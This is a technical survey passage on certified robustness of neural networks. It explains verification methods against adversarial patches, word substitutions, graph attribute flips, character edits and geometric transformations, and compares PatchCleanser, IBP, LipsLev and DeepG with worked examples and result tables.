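The 96.0% for one pixel is far above the zeros for ConvBig and the CIFAR-10 network in the earlier table, even though both the first-layer formula and the propagation are cruder here. Training for the certificate can therefore matter more than the tightness of the last step. But it greatly reduces ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the network for ten pixels classifies only 37.0% of unaltered images correctly.

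Fully connected networks did much better than convolutional ones in these tests. With ten changed pixels on CIFAR-10, a convolutional network reached only 13.8%. A likely reason is that a 3 × 3 filter covers only nine pixels, so an attacker who can change ten pixels can change all the inputs to any given neuron. Each neuron's interval is then as wide as if the attacker could change the whole image. Chiang and colleagues enlarged the first filters to 11 × 11 to reduce this effect, but it was not enough.

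### What leads in 2025 and 2026

The leading certified patch defences no longer use bound propagation. Chiang and colleagues doubted that their method would scale to ImageNet, and *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field then moved to two other approaches.

Smoothing methods classify many small pieces of an image separately and take the most common class. A patch touches only a limited number of pieces, so it cannot change the result if the majority is large enough. Masking methods hide parts of the image until the patch is covered.

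The best-known masking method is PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal introduced in 2022. It uses a set of masks in which at least one completely covers any possible patch. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses the 36 windows of 9 × 9 pixels described above as masks for 5 × 5 patches. PatchCleanser classifies the image once under each mask. If all the predictions agree, it returns that label. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and adds every other mask in turn. If the prediction stays the same with every added mask, PatchCleanser returns it. If this happens for none of these masks, it returns the majority label.

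To certify a clean image, the defender checks that the network gives the correct label under every pair of masks, including each mask on its own. With 36 masks this takes 666 predictions. The proof is short:

- Some mask M hides the patch completely, so under M the attacked image is identical to the clean one.
- The prediction under M is therefore correct, and it stays correct whichever mask is added. If all the one-mask predictions agree, they agree on the correct label.
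- A mask with a wrong prediction cannot survive the second round, because adding M to it hides the patch and restores the correct label.
- If the correct label is in the minority, M itself survives the second round. If it is in the majority, no wrong label survives, and PatchCleanser returns the majority label.

The masking proof uses only the network's predictions, so it works with large pretrained networks that verifiers cannot handle. Bound propagation has to cover every possible content of the patch, whereas masking removes the content and leaves a finite number of images to classify. For patches covering about 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, IBP gave a certified accuracy of 30.3%. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 56.2% for an early smoothing method and 89.1% for PatchCleanser with a vision transformer. Part of PatchCleanser's advantage comes from its stronger classifier.

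On ImageNet, the results for a patch covering 2% of the image are:

| Defence | Type | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | Masking | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser with Greedy Cutout training | Masking | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| PatchCURE | Masking | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| VOT | Smoothing | 71.4% | 41.2% |

The figures for PatchCleanser come from *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), those for the specially trained version from Lyu and colleagues, and the other two from Zhou and colleagues. Plain PatchCleanser certifies more images than PatchCURE, which was designed mainly to make masking faster, although the MRCert paper calls PatchCURE the state of the art in masking.

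*CertMask* itself reports 75.5% with a single round of masking, which would be the highest figure. Its masks cover every patch position k times. When the predictions disagree, it returns the label that appears exactly k times, or the majority label if there is none. The theorems in *CertMask* show that the masks cover the patch often enough, but not that this rule returns the correct label. Suppose it uses 36 masks and k = 6. The attacker may be able to control the 30 predictions in which the patch is at least partly visible. If 29 of them switch to the same wrong label and one stays correct, the correct label has seven votes, no label has exactly six, and the wrong label wins by majority. The 75.5% is therefore not comparable with the figures in the table.

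A single round of masking is enough if the goal is only to detect an attack, not to recover the correct label. If every one-mask prediction on the clean image is correct, any patch that changes the predicted label makes at least one masked prediction disagree with the unmasked one, and the system can raise an alarm. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* that almost all effective methods for certified detection use masks, and that before their work the best of them failed on about a quarter of ImageNet images.

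Masking depends on the network still recognizing an object when part of it is hidden. A mask over the centre of a German speed-limit sign can hide the digits. Saxena and colleagues found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of German traffic-sign images with normally trained networks, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs with the smaller network. Training on images with two masks raised the overall figures to 53.5% and 60.0%.

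PatchCleanser's certificate also requires the clean image, which a deployed system may not have. If the patch has already changed the network's prediction, the same check always fails on the attacked image. MRCert addresses this by combining up to four masks. It certified the correct label for 35.1% of the successfully attacked images in a test with real attacks on ImageNet using 16 × 16 pixel patches, compared with none for PatchCURE. In exchange, its certified accuracy on clean images is lower, at 39.5% for the 2% patch in the table.

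These defences certify the network together with its masks and voting rule, which needs 36 to 666 predictions per image in the traffic-sign setup. They do not show that the network is safe on its own, which is what a verifier such as CROWN examines. In Saxena and colleagues' tests, without the defence, the ResNet-50 with mask-aware training classified 97.9% of clean images correctly, but only 80.7% under attack. Proving that no patch can fool the network alone still requires bound propagation or an exact verifier.

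Masking is also much less practical against scattered pixels. On an MNIST image with t = 4, a covering made of masks that each hide 99 pixels would need at least 4,150 blocks, and checking every pair would take 8.6 million predictions. Larger masks would reduce this number but hide more of the digit. CoVerD also uses covering blocks, but it lets the pixels in each block vary freely instead of hiding them, and it needs only one propagation for each block it can verify directly.

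## Word substitutions and other discrete edits

A text classifier first looks up each word in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers. The rest of the network takes only these vectors as input. An attacker who edits the text can therefore choose among the vectors in the table, but cannot move a vector by an arbitrary small amount.

In the usual perturbation set, each word w_i has a list S(w_i) of permitted synonyms, and the attacker may replace at most δ words. If e(w) is the embedding of the word w, and a_i is the part of the coefficients that belongs to position i, the linear bound on a sentence of n words is

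b + a_1·e(w_1) + a_2·e(w_2) + … + a_n·e(w_n).

### Synonym lists and the number of sentences

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, build the lists from an earlier attack algorithm. For each word, they take the eight nearest neighbours in an embedding space that keeps synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. They then use a language model to remove substitutes that make the sentence too improbable. In the original attack, each replacement could change which further replacements were allowed. Jia and colleagues fix the lists in advance, so the choice at one position does not affect the others. The exact algorithms below depend on this independence.

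In this setting, the attacker may replace every word. The median film review in the IMDB dataset then has 10^31 possible versions, and the review with the most has 10^271. At a million predictions per second, checking every version of the median review would take about 3 × 10^17 years.

With a small budget, enumeration can be practical. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, point out that for a fixed budget δ the number of sentences grows only polynomially with the length of the text, though δ is the exponent. A sentence of 32 words with eight synonyms each has 256 versions with one replacement and about 32,000 with up to two, but about 2.4 × 10^11 with up to six. For one or two replacements, a user can run the network on every version and get the exact answer. Bounds are needed for larger budgets, and for training, where the worst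 case must be re-estimated at every step.

### The dynamic program

Xu and colleagues concretize the linear bound with a dynamic program, which solves the problem for the first word, then for the first two, and so on. Let g(i, j) be the smallest value of b plus the first i terms when the attacker has replaced exactly j of the first i words. Their Theorem 2 amounts to four lines:

1. g(0, 0) = b
2. g(i, 0) = g(i − 1, 0) + a_i·e(w_i)
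3. g(i, j) = the smaller of g(i − 1, j) + a_i·e(w_i) and g(i − 1, j − 1) + min of a_i·e(w) over w in S(w_i)
4. lower number = the smallest of g(n, 0), g(n, 1), …, g(n, δ)

Line 1 starts with the constant. Line 2 covers the case without replacements, where each word adds its original term. Line 3 covers the two cases at word i. If the attacker keeps the word, all j replacements are among the earlier words. If the attacker replaces it, j − 1 replacements are among the earlier words, and the attacker picks the synonym with the smallest term. Line 4 lets the attacker use less than the full budget. Entries with j greater than i are impossible and count as infinite. For the upper number, every minimum becomes a maximum.

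In a three-word example, a lower bound on the margin equals 1.2 for the original sentence. The most harmful synonym for each word lowers the bound by 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, respectively. The table is easier to read if each entry includes the original terms of the words not yet processed, which does not change the last row.

| Words processed | 0 replaced | 1 replaced | 2 replaced | 3 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
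| 0 | 1.2 | | | |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | | |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The lower number is 0.3 for δ = 1, which proves the label, and −0.2 for δ = 2, which proves nothing.

#### Choosing the δ largest drops

The dynamic program is more general than this problem requires. Since the lists are independent, each word has a fixed drop,

D_i = a_i·e(w_i) − min of a_i·e(w) over w in S(w_i),

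or zero if every synonym raises the bound. The worst attack therefore replaces the δ words with the largest drops, as in the top-t bound for pixels. In the example, 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3 and 1.2 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −0.2, the same numbers as before.

Selecting the largest drops takes on the order of n steps, while the dynamic program takes about nδ. The difference matters little for small δ, because both methods first compute the drops. With eight synonyms per word, computing the drops takes nine dot products per word, compared with one to evaluate the original sentence.

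The dynamic program is still useful when some edits use more of the attacker's budget than others, for example when the budget limits changed letters instead of changed words. Choosing the largest drops is then no longer optimal, since one replacement that changes many letters may cause a smaller drop than two replacements that each change only a few. If j counts letters, the dynamic program still gives the exact minimum.

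### Boxes, hulls and balls around the embeddings

IBP cannot use a list of vectors directly because it needs an interval for each coordinate. Jia and colleagues therefore enclose the embeddings of a word and its synonyms in the smallest axis-aligned box that contains them. The resulting bound can be very loose. For example, suppose a word has the embedding (0, 0), its synonyms have the embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the linear function has coefficients (1, −1). The function is 0 for all three words, so the true minimum is 0, but the box also contains (−1, 1), where the function is −2.

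The convex hull of the three vectors is the line segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), and it gives the exact value, 0. The smallest ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls around the original word that contain both synonyms have radii 1, √2 and 2, and all three give −2, which is no better than the box.

The looseness of the box depends on how the embeddings are oriented. If we rotate the plane by 45 degrees, the three vectors lie on a coordinate axis, the box shrinks to the segment, and the bound is exact. Jia and colleagues therefore add a trainable layer that transforms each embedding before they compute the box. Training for the IBP bound tends to make this layer arrange the embeddings so that boxes fit them well. On IMDB, their models kept 75% accuracy when an attack algorithm chose the substitutions, compared with 8% for normally trained models and 35% for models trained on randomly altered reviews.

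#### Adding the budget

Boxes and hulls for single words do not limit how many words change. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, add a limit of δ replacements by working with whole sentences. For δ = 1, they take the convex hull of the original sentence and all sentences with one replacement, which they call a simplex. For larger δ, they scale this set about the original sentence by a factor of δ. The scaled set contains every sentence with δ replacements, because each such sentence is the average of δ scaled single replacements.

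To compare these sets, we can describe a point by how far each word has moved towards each of its synonyms, as a fraction of the full distance. The convex hull of all permitted sentences imposes two limits: the fractions for each word add up to at most 1, and all the fractions together add up to at most δ. The proof is the same as for few-pixel changes. The stretched simplex keeps only the second limit, so a single word can move δ times as far as its synonym. Separate hulls for the words keep only the first. The three-word example shows the effect:

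| Set | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted sentences, or their hull | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Separate hulls, no budget | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Stretched simplex | 0.3 | −0.6 | −1.5 |

For δ ≥ 2, the stretched simplex is worse in this example than ignoring the budget. Xu and colleagues describe the same problem for IBP on Transformers, networks in which every word can influence the representation of every other. If the first layer processes each word separately, each of its neurons depends on only one word, and the simplex makes the neuron's interval δ times as wide as necessary. The simplex works better for the convolutional networks that Huang and colleagues used, because their first-layer neurons each take several words or characters as input.

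Huang and colleagues also show why testing with an attack algorithm is not enough. They allowed up to three keyboard typos per sentence in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. A network trained on adversarial examples was 74.9% accurate against a standard attack. But when the researchers tried every permitted combination of typos, up to 1.4 million per sentence, the network classified only 25.8% of the sentences correctly in all versions. The network trained with IBP scored 73.1% on both tests, but its accuracy on unaltered sentences was 74.2%, compared with 79.0% for the adversarially trained network.

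Synonyms that are far apart in the embedding space also make the simplex large. When Huang and colleagues switched to embeddings that place synonyms close together, IBP verified up to 33.2% more examples.

#### Balls without a synonym list

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, let the embedding of each perturbed word move anywhere within an ℓp ball of radius ε, rather than using synonym lists. They concretize with the dual norm for each word and add up the resulting decreases in the lower bound. They then search for the largest ε they can verify. To judge the result, they search the whole vocabulary for the nearest word that changes the label.

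On SST, with one perturbed word and the ℓ2 norm, the average certified radius was 0.454 for a one-layer Transformer, and the nearest harmful word was at an average distance of 0.658. With three layers, the radius fell to 0.173, while the distance fell only to 0.590. These averages come from only ten sentences per model. IBP certified a radius of less than one billionth for the three-layer model.

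A certified radius is hard to translate into a statement about text. It covers every word whose embedding lies inside the ball, including words that no attacker would consider synonyms. If the ball contains no other word's embedding, the radius covers no actual substitution. A ball large enough to contain the listed synonyms may also contain points that correspond to no word but where the network fails.

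Shi and colleagues run their method separately for each choice of perturbed positions. A single run could cover all choices by summing the δ largest values of ε‖a_i‖q in the linear bound, but the relaxations would then be looser, as with patches at an unknown position.

### Verified accuracy on SST-2 in 2020

Xu and colleagues tested their dynamic program on SST-2, the two-label version of SST, with small one-layer networks and sentences cut to 32 words. The table gives the percentage of test sentences they verified for a Transformer. "Forward" means the verifier expresses each hidden neuron's bounds as linear functions of the input, starting from the first layer, and concretizes them. "Backward" means a CROWN pass from the output.

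| Training | Verifier | No edits | δ = 1 | δ = 3 | δ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | IBP | 82.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Normal | Forward | 82.0 | 60.6 | 40.5 | 35.0 |
| Normal | Forward, then backward | 82.0 | 65.0 | 44.5 | 38.7 |
| IBP | IBP | 78.7 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| Linear bounds, then IBP | IBP, then backward | 78.5 | 77.3 | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| Linear bounds throughout | IBP, then backward | 79.2 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 73.9 |

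For the normally trained Transformer, the best method verified 65.0% of sentences with one replacement and 38.7% with six. The table does not include an upper limit, so it is unclear how much of this decline comes from real attacks. For δ = 1, running the network on at most 256 versions of each sentence would have given the exact answer. For a normally trained LSTM, a network that reads the words in order, the linear bounds verified 0% for every budget, and IBP verified 0.6%.

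The IBP results do not change with the budget δ because IBP never uses it. IBP encloses each word and its synonyms in a box at the input, then treats all the boxes as independent, so every hidden interval allows for all the words changing at once, even if δ = 1. The stretched simplex would take δ into account, but Xu and colleagues did not use it, for the reason given above and because it needs a linear first layer.

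The last two rows of the table use IBP for the hidden neurons and the dynamic program only for the output, so the budget affects the last step but not the relaxations. When training ended with IBP, the network had learned to withstand changes to all words, and the budget changed the verified share by only 0.2 percentage points. When training used linear bounds with δ = 1 throughout, the verified share fell by 3.1 points between δ = 1 and δ = 6. In the forward method, the budget also limits the hidden intervals, and the results depend on it much more.

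These networks are very small by current standards. Shi and colleagues had already left out BERT, a widely used pretrained Transformer from 2018, because it was too hard to verify with tight bounds.

### Graphs with a local and a global budget

Some discrete inputs need more than one budget. In a citation network, for example, nodes are papers, links are citations, and each paper has binary attributes that record which words it contains. A graph convolutional network predicts a paper's topic from the attributes of the paper and its neighbours, so an attacker can change the prediction for one paper by editing others.

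Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, let the attacker flip at most q attributes of any one node and at most Q in total. The backward pass produces a coefficient for each attribute of each node, and the formula for the contribution of a pixel with range [0, 1] then gives the drop from each flip.

To find the exact minimum, the verifier keeps the q largest drops at each node, then adds up the Q largest of those it kept. To see why this is correct, suppose the best attack uses a flip outside a node's q largest. Since the attack makes at most q flips at that node, it leaves at least one of the q largest unused, and swapping that one in does at least as much harm. So the attacker needs only the flips kept in the first step, and any Q of these respect the local budget.

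For example, suppose the margin bound is 1.5 and single flips can lower it by 0.9 and 0.8 at one node and by 0.3 at another. With Q = 2 and no local budget, the bound falls to −0.2. With q = 1, the attacker can make only one flip per node, so the bound is 0.3.

Zügner and Günnemann use the same two selections to compute exact intervals for the first hidden layer. For later layers they use interval arithmetic, which no longer enforces the budgets. They also evaluate the real network on the worst-case flips, which sometimes gives an actual attack. Training with these bounds increased the share of certified nodes by up to a factor of four.

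Edits to the links are harder to handle, because the links determine the matrix the network uses to combine neighbouring nodes at every layer. Editing a link therefore changes the function as well as its input, so a single linear function of the attributes no longer describes the attack. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) handles such edits, also with local and global budgets. With local budgets, it scales to PubMed, a citation graph with 19,717 nodes.

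### Insertions and deletions

Deleting a word, unlike replacing one, moves all the later words forward by one position, so they are multiplied by different coefficients. For example, a linear function with coefficients (1, −1, 1, −1) and b = 0 has the value 2 on a sentence with the one-dimensional embeddings (1, 0, 1, 0). Replacing any one word by another with embedding 0 or 1 lowers this value by at most 1. Deleting the first word and filling the gap at the end with a zero gives (0, 1, 0, 0) and lowers the value to −1, a drop of 3. With deletions, the drop from an edit depends on the earlier edits, so a verifier cannot just add up the largest individual drops.

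The dynamic program can be extended to this case. Its state then has to record the number of original words processed, words written and edits used. At each step the attacker keeps, replaces, deletes or inserts a word. For n words and δ edits there are on the order of nδ² states, so the exact minimum of a given linear function is still practical to compute. Finding a good linear function is harder, because it has to hold for all the shifted sentences and their different lengths. The relaxations of the hidden neurons at each position would have to cover several different words, and would probably be loose as a result.

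Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) avoid linear bounds in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. As with few-pixel changes, the bounding box is useless, because even when only replacements are allowed, it covers every text of the same length.

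Their method, LipsLev, instead bounds how much a single edit can change the margin of a convolutional classifier. This bound G is a product of three kinds of factors:

- The embedding factor is the largest length of any embedding or distance between two embeddings, since an insertion adds a vector and a replacement exchanges one for another.
- Each convolutional layer contributes the sum of the norms of its filter's slices, because a character falls under each slice once as the filter moves along the text.
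- The last factor is the dual norm of the difference between the output weights of the two classes.

The network sums its hidden values over all positions before the output layer, so shifting the rest of the text does not change the sum. If the margin is m, the certificate covers m/G edits, rounded down. The calculation takes one run of the network.

The next table gives results for character edits in per cent. The exact figures come from running the network on every text at distance 1.

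| Dataset | No edits | Exact, 1 edit | IBP, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | LipsLev, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8 | 62.1 | 29.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 | 64.0 | 39.7 | 33.9 | 14.7 | 1.0 |
| IMDB | 74.6 | 67.4 | 61.5 | 31.4 | 5.9 |
| Fake-News | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 75.3 |

IBP verifies more texts than LipsLev on SST-2 and IMDB, but it has no practical use here because it took slightly longer than the exact check. To handle insertions and deletions, it has to run every edited text through the first part of the network, up to 85,686 of them on AG-News. LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds per text or less and was the only one of the three methods that could handle two edits. The Fake-News figures for all methods come from only 50 texts.

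The guarantees come with a large loss of accuracy. LipsLev requires networks whose margins change slowly, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues enforce this by dividing each layer's output by that layer's bound. In a separate comparison on SST-2, where always guessing the more common label gives 55.7% accuracy, this division reduced accuracy on unaltered sentences from 86–89% to 63–67%.

### Certificates for language models in 2025 and 2026

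LipsLev does not cover Transformers, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues give three reasons. Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Transformers without a tokenizer do poorly on character-level tasks. With a tokenizer, which merges neighbouring characters into tokens, a single typo can change how the text is divided. Word substitutions have the same problem, because a synonym with more tokens than the original word shifts every token after it. The attack is then no longer a pure replacement.

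Bound-propagation research on Transformers still uses ℓp balls. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) defines robustness by an ℓp ball of radius ε around each perturbed word and measures the largest ε that can be proved, as Shi and colleagues did six years earlier. A better relaxation can increase that radius, but it does not make the radius easier to translate into a statement about text.

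Randomized smoothing, which returns the most common label among many randomly altered copies of a text, can handle more complex edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite versions from 2023 and 2024 that cover insertions and deletions, and one of these also covers reordered words. The certificates hold only with high probability, and they apply to the majority vote, not to a single run of the network.

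For a large model, one can also estimate how often random substitutions change the label. Yang and colleagues calculate that about 26,500 random versions of a text are enough to estimate, to within one percentage point and with 99% confidence, the share of all versions that keep the correct label, whether the text has 10^31 versions or 10^271. In more than 90% of the regions they examined for BERT on IMDB, the label stayed correct under random substitutions with a probability above 0.9. But attackers don't choose substitutions at random, and Yang and colleagues' search algorithm fooled the same model on more than 89% of reviews, changing 4.5 words on average.

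## Rotation, blur, lighting and other changes set by a few parameters

Rotating an image changes most of its pixels, but a single number, the angle, determines every change. As the angle varies, the image moves along a curve in the space of all possible images. With two parameters, such as a horizontal and a vertical shift, the possible images form a curved surface. The bounding box of such a curve or surface contains far more images than the transformation can produce, because it lets each pixel take its value from a different angle or shift. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that ℓp balls have the same problem, because a ball large enough to contain the transformed images is usually too loose to prove anything.

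A verifier can keep the pixels tied together by bounding each one with linear functions of the parameters κ:

w_i·κ + c_i ≤ x_i ≤ W_i·κ + C_i for every κ in the parameter box.

To concretize a lower bound a·x + b, the verifier replaces each x_i with its lower function where a_i is positive and its upper function where a_i is negative. The result is a linear function of κ, which often has only one to four components, and the box formula gives the function's minimum. The verifier does the same for every hidden neuron.

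### Two pixels and one angle

Suppose an image can rotate by up to 10 degrees, and let t be the angle as a fraction of that maximum. Two of its pixels have the values

x1 = 0.2 + 0.6t² and x2 = 0.3 + 0.4t,

and the lower bound on the margin is 2x1 − 2x2 + 0.8. Its true minimum is 0.467, at t = 1/3.

The pixel box allows x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0.7 together, although the first value occurs at t = 0 and the second at t = 1. The box therefore gives 0.4 − 1.4 + 0.8 = −0.2, and the proof fails. For the parameter form, we can bound x1 from below by its tangent at t = 0.5, 0.05 + 0.6t. The bound becomes 0.3 + 0.4t, with minimum 0.3.

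Splitting the range of angles and keeping the worst result improves both methods, but at different rates:

| Equal pieces | Pixel boxes | Linear in the angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.425 |
| 4 | 0.275 | 0.456 |

Each halving cuts the error of the boxes roughly in half and the error of the linear form to a quarter. This is typical of smooth curves, because an interval's error is proportional to its width and a well-chosen line's error is proportional to the width squared.

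Some splitting of the parameter range may be unavoidable even with perfect pixel bounds, because a single run must also prove the label on the convex hull of the transformed images. For rotations, the hull contains blends of rotated images, such as the average of an image turned 30 degrees left and the same image turned 30 degrees right. The network may misclassify these blends. A range with one or two parameters is easy to split.

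### Brightness, contrast and blur

Changing the contrast by a factor α and the brightness by β turns the pixel value x0_i into α·x0_i + β. This is linear in α and β because the original image is fixed. The lower and upper functions are therefore the same, and the rule for linear images makes the last step exact.

In the running example with four pixels, a·x0 = −1.25 and the coefficients add up to 0.5, so the bound on the margin is 3.25 − 1.25α + 0.5β. If α ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and β from −0.1 to 0.1, the minimum is 1.70. The pixel box gives only 0.52, because it allows some pixels to brighten while others darken.

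At the upper end of both ranges, pixel 2 would have a brightness of 1.18, which would be clipped to 1 in a real image file. The clipped image no longer has the form α·x0 + β, so the proof does not cover it. A user can add the clipping layer from the section on boxes or restrict α and β so that no pixel leaves the valid range.

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and the grid of weights is called the kernel. In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) use a parameter z to change the kernel linearly from the identity at z = 0 to a chosen blur at z = 1. For a 3 × 3 motion blur along a diagonal, the central weight is 1 − 2z/3 and the two neighbours on that diagonal each have weight z/3. A pixel with value 0.9 and neighbours 0.3 and 0.6 then becomes 0.9 − 0.3z.

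Since convolution is linear, the verifier convolves the image once with the part of the kernel that multiplies z and once with the constant part. The first result gives the weights and the second gives the biases of a linear layer that takes only z as input and feeds into the network. The same construction works for sharpening and for box blur, which averages all nine pixels equally.

This perturbation set is the line segment between the sharp image and the fully blurred one. A linear bound's minimum over the set is therefore the smaller of its values at those two images. The segment does not contain every weaker blur. For example, a 5 × 5 motion blur at half strength is a faint blur laid over a sharp image, which is different from a 3 × 3 blur at full strength.

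An earlier method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed uses a pixel box instead, with each pixel ranging from the smallest to the largest value in its neighbourhood. The box covers every kernel with non-negative weights that sum to 1, but even for 3 × 3 kernels the method verified only 0% to 30% of images on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. It verified nothing on the networks that Brückner and Lomuscio tested, while their own method verified most cases with small kernels and weak perturbations.

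*Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) returns to more general kernels and adds independent noise on each pixel. By the rule for Minkowski sums, noise of up to ε per pixel lowers the minimum of a given linear bound by a further ε‖a‖1.

### Rotation and DeepG

To compute a pixel of a rotated image, software rotates the pixel's position back into the original image. This position usually falls between pixels, so the software blends the four surrounding values by bilinear interpolation. Within one grid cell, the blend has the form A + Bv + Cw + Dvw, where v and w are the position's coordinates, which depend on the sine and cosine of the angle. As the angle changes, the position moves into other cells, where A, B, C and D differ. The pixel's value can therefore rise and fall several times, with kinks where the position crosses a cell boundary.

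One could relax the sine, the cosine, the products and the interpolation separately, as CROWN does with the layers of a network, but then the errors accumulate. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead bound the whole transformation at once. Their system, DeepG, finds a lower line for each pixel in three steps:

1. It samples some angles, computes the pixel's value at each, and solves a small linear program for the line that lies below all the samples with the smallest average gap.
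2. It bounds how far this line rises above the true curve between the samples. To do so, it bounds the slope of the difference, which limits how much the difference can change within a piece of the range, and keeps splitting the pieces with the largest possible violation until the remaining error is at most a tolerance ε.
3. It lowers the line by this amount, which makes it valid for every angle.

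In their example, a pixel has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 at angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians. The linear program returns the line 1.07 − 0.90φ. This line is invalid near φ = 0, where it exceeds 1, the largest value a pixel can have. The second step finds a violation of 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02, so the line is lowered by their sum, 0.10, to 0.97 − 0.90φ.

The same steps work for several parameters and for combined transformations, including changes of contrast and brightness. Balunović and colleagues passed the resulting bounds to DeepPoly, a verifier similar to CROWN, and compared them with pixel boxes on the same pieces of the parameter range. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images that were verified. The MNIST networks have 9,618 neurons and the CIFAR-10 networks have 45,216.

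| Dataset and parameter range | Pixel boxes | DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 7.1 | 87.8 |
| MNIST, shift ±2 pixels in each direction | 0.0 | 77.0 |
| MNIST, scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 0.0 | 34.0 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 28.4 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 0.0 | 54.2 |

In the third row, an attack that tried 100 random parameter settings per image found no misclassifications. Many of the unverified images may therefore be robust, although a random attack is too weak to show this.

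Bounding the transformation as a whole also worked better in a separate test. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, DeepG verified 90% of images, compared with 14% when Balunović and colleagues relaxed each operation separately with linear bounds and 0% with intervals. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) also notes that propagating bounds through an image transformation often gives loose results.

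How a network is trained affects verification as much as the bounds do. For shifts of up to two pixels, DeepG verified 12% of images on a normally trained MNIST network, 46.5% after training on shifted images, and 77% after training on shifted images and adversarial noise. The noise training probably helps because the gap between each pixel's lower and upper linear bounds acts like independent noise.

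DeepG also worked on a residual network with 312,000 neurons. For rotations of up to 2 degrees in either direction, it verified 91.1% of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, while pixel boxes verified 1.3%. The verifier took 528 seconds per image on average, but computing the pixel bounds took about 25 seconds.

### Several lines per pixel

Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, bound each pixel from below by the highest of several lines and from above by the lowest of several lines. They fit each line to one part of the parameter range but require it to bound the pixel over the whole range, then correct the result as DeepG does.

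In the two-pixel example, x1 lies above its tangents at t = 0.25 and t = 0.75, so it also lies above the higher of the two. Using both tangents gives a lower bound of 0.425 over the whole range, the same as for two separate pieces, but the verifier runs only once. Because the bound has a kink, concretization becomes a small linear program. A CROWN-type verifier could avoid this program by using a weighted average of the two tangents, which is also a valid linear lower bound. Weights of 5/6 and 1/6 also give 0.425.

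Extra lines do not always help. If x1 were concave, the straight line between its endpoints would already be the best convex lower bound, and only splitting could improve on it. Batten and colleagues observe that two lines help less when a pixel's curve has many bends.

They used VENUS, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, to test two lines per pixel on 50 MNIST images without splitting the range. For a small convolutional network, the share of verified images rose from 20% to 48% for rotations of up to 10 degrees, from 18% to 50% for shearing, and from 0% to 32% for shifts. The average time for rotation fell from 1,447 to 1,044 seconds because fewer images reached the 30-minute limit.

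Splitting the range to use extra lines added little. On the CIFAR-10 network with combined rotation and shearing, VENUS verified 65.0% with one line per pixel and 66.0% with two, compared with 54.2% for DeepG. Most of the gain over DeepG comes from the stronger verifier and from restricting pixels to their valid range.

A counterexample found inside an enclosing set may not be a real transformed image. For shearing on a two-layer network, VENUS reported counterexamples for 80% of the images with one line per pixel and for 74% with two, and it proved the remaining 26% robust. So with one line, at least 6% of the images had a counterexample that no actual shear can produce. Before reporting an attack, a verifier should search the parameter range for a real transformation that changes the label.

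### Many small pieces on a GPU

The fastest precise method in 2026 uses one line per pixel and many pieces. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) rewrites DeepG's steps so that a GPU can process all pixels at once. The paper proves that the best line in the first step always touches at least one sample. With one parameter, the program can therefore try each sample and compute the best slope with a direct formula instead of a linear programming solver. The correction step uses a fixed grid of angles in place of repeated splitting.

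The Super-DeepG tool is a custom auto_LiRPA layer that users put in front of the network, and CROWN then computes the output bounds. The table compares methods for rotations of ±30° on an MNIST network that classifies 98 of the 100 test images correctly. The percentages are out of all 100 images.

| Method | Width of each piece | Verified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | 6° | 86% | 48.4 |
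| Super-DeepG | 6° | 86% | 0.13 |
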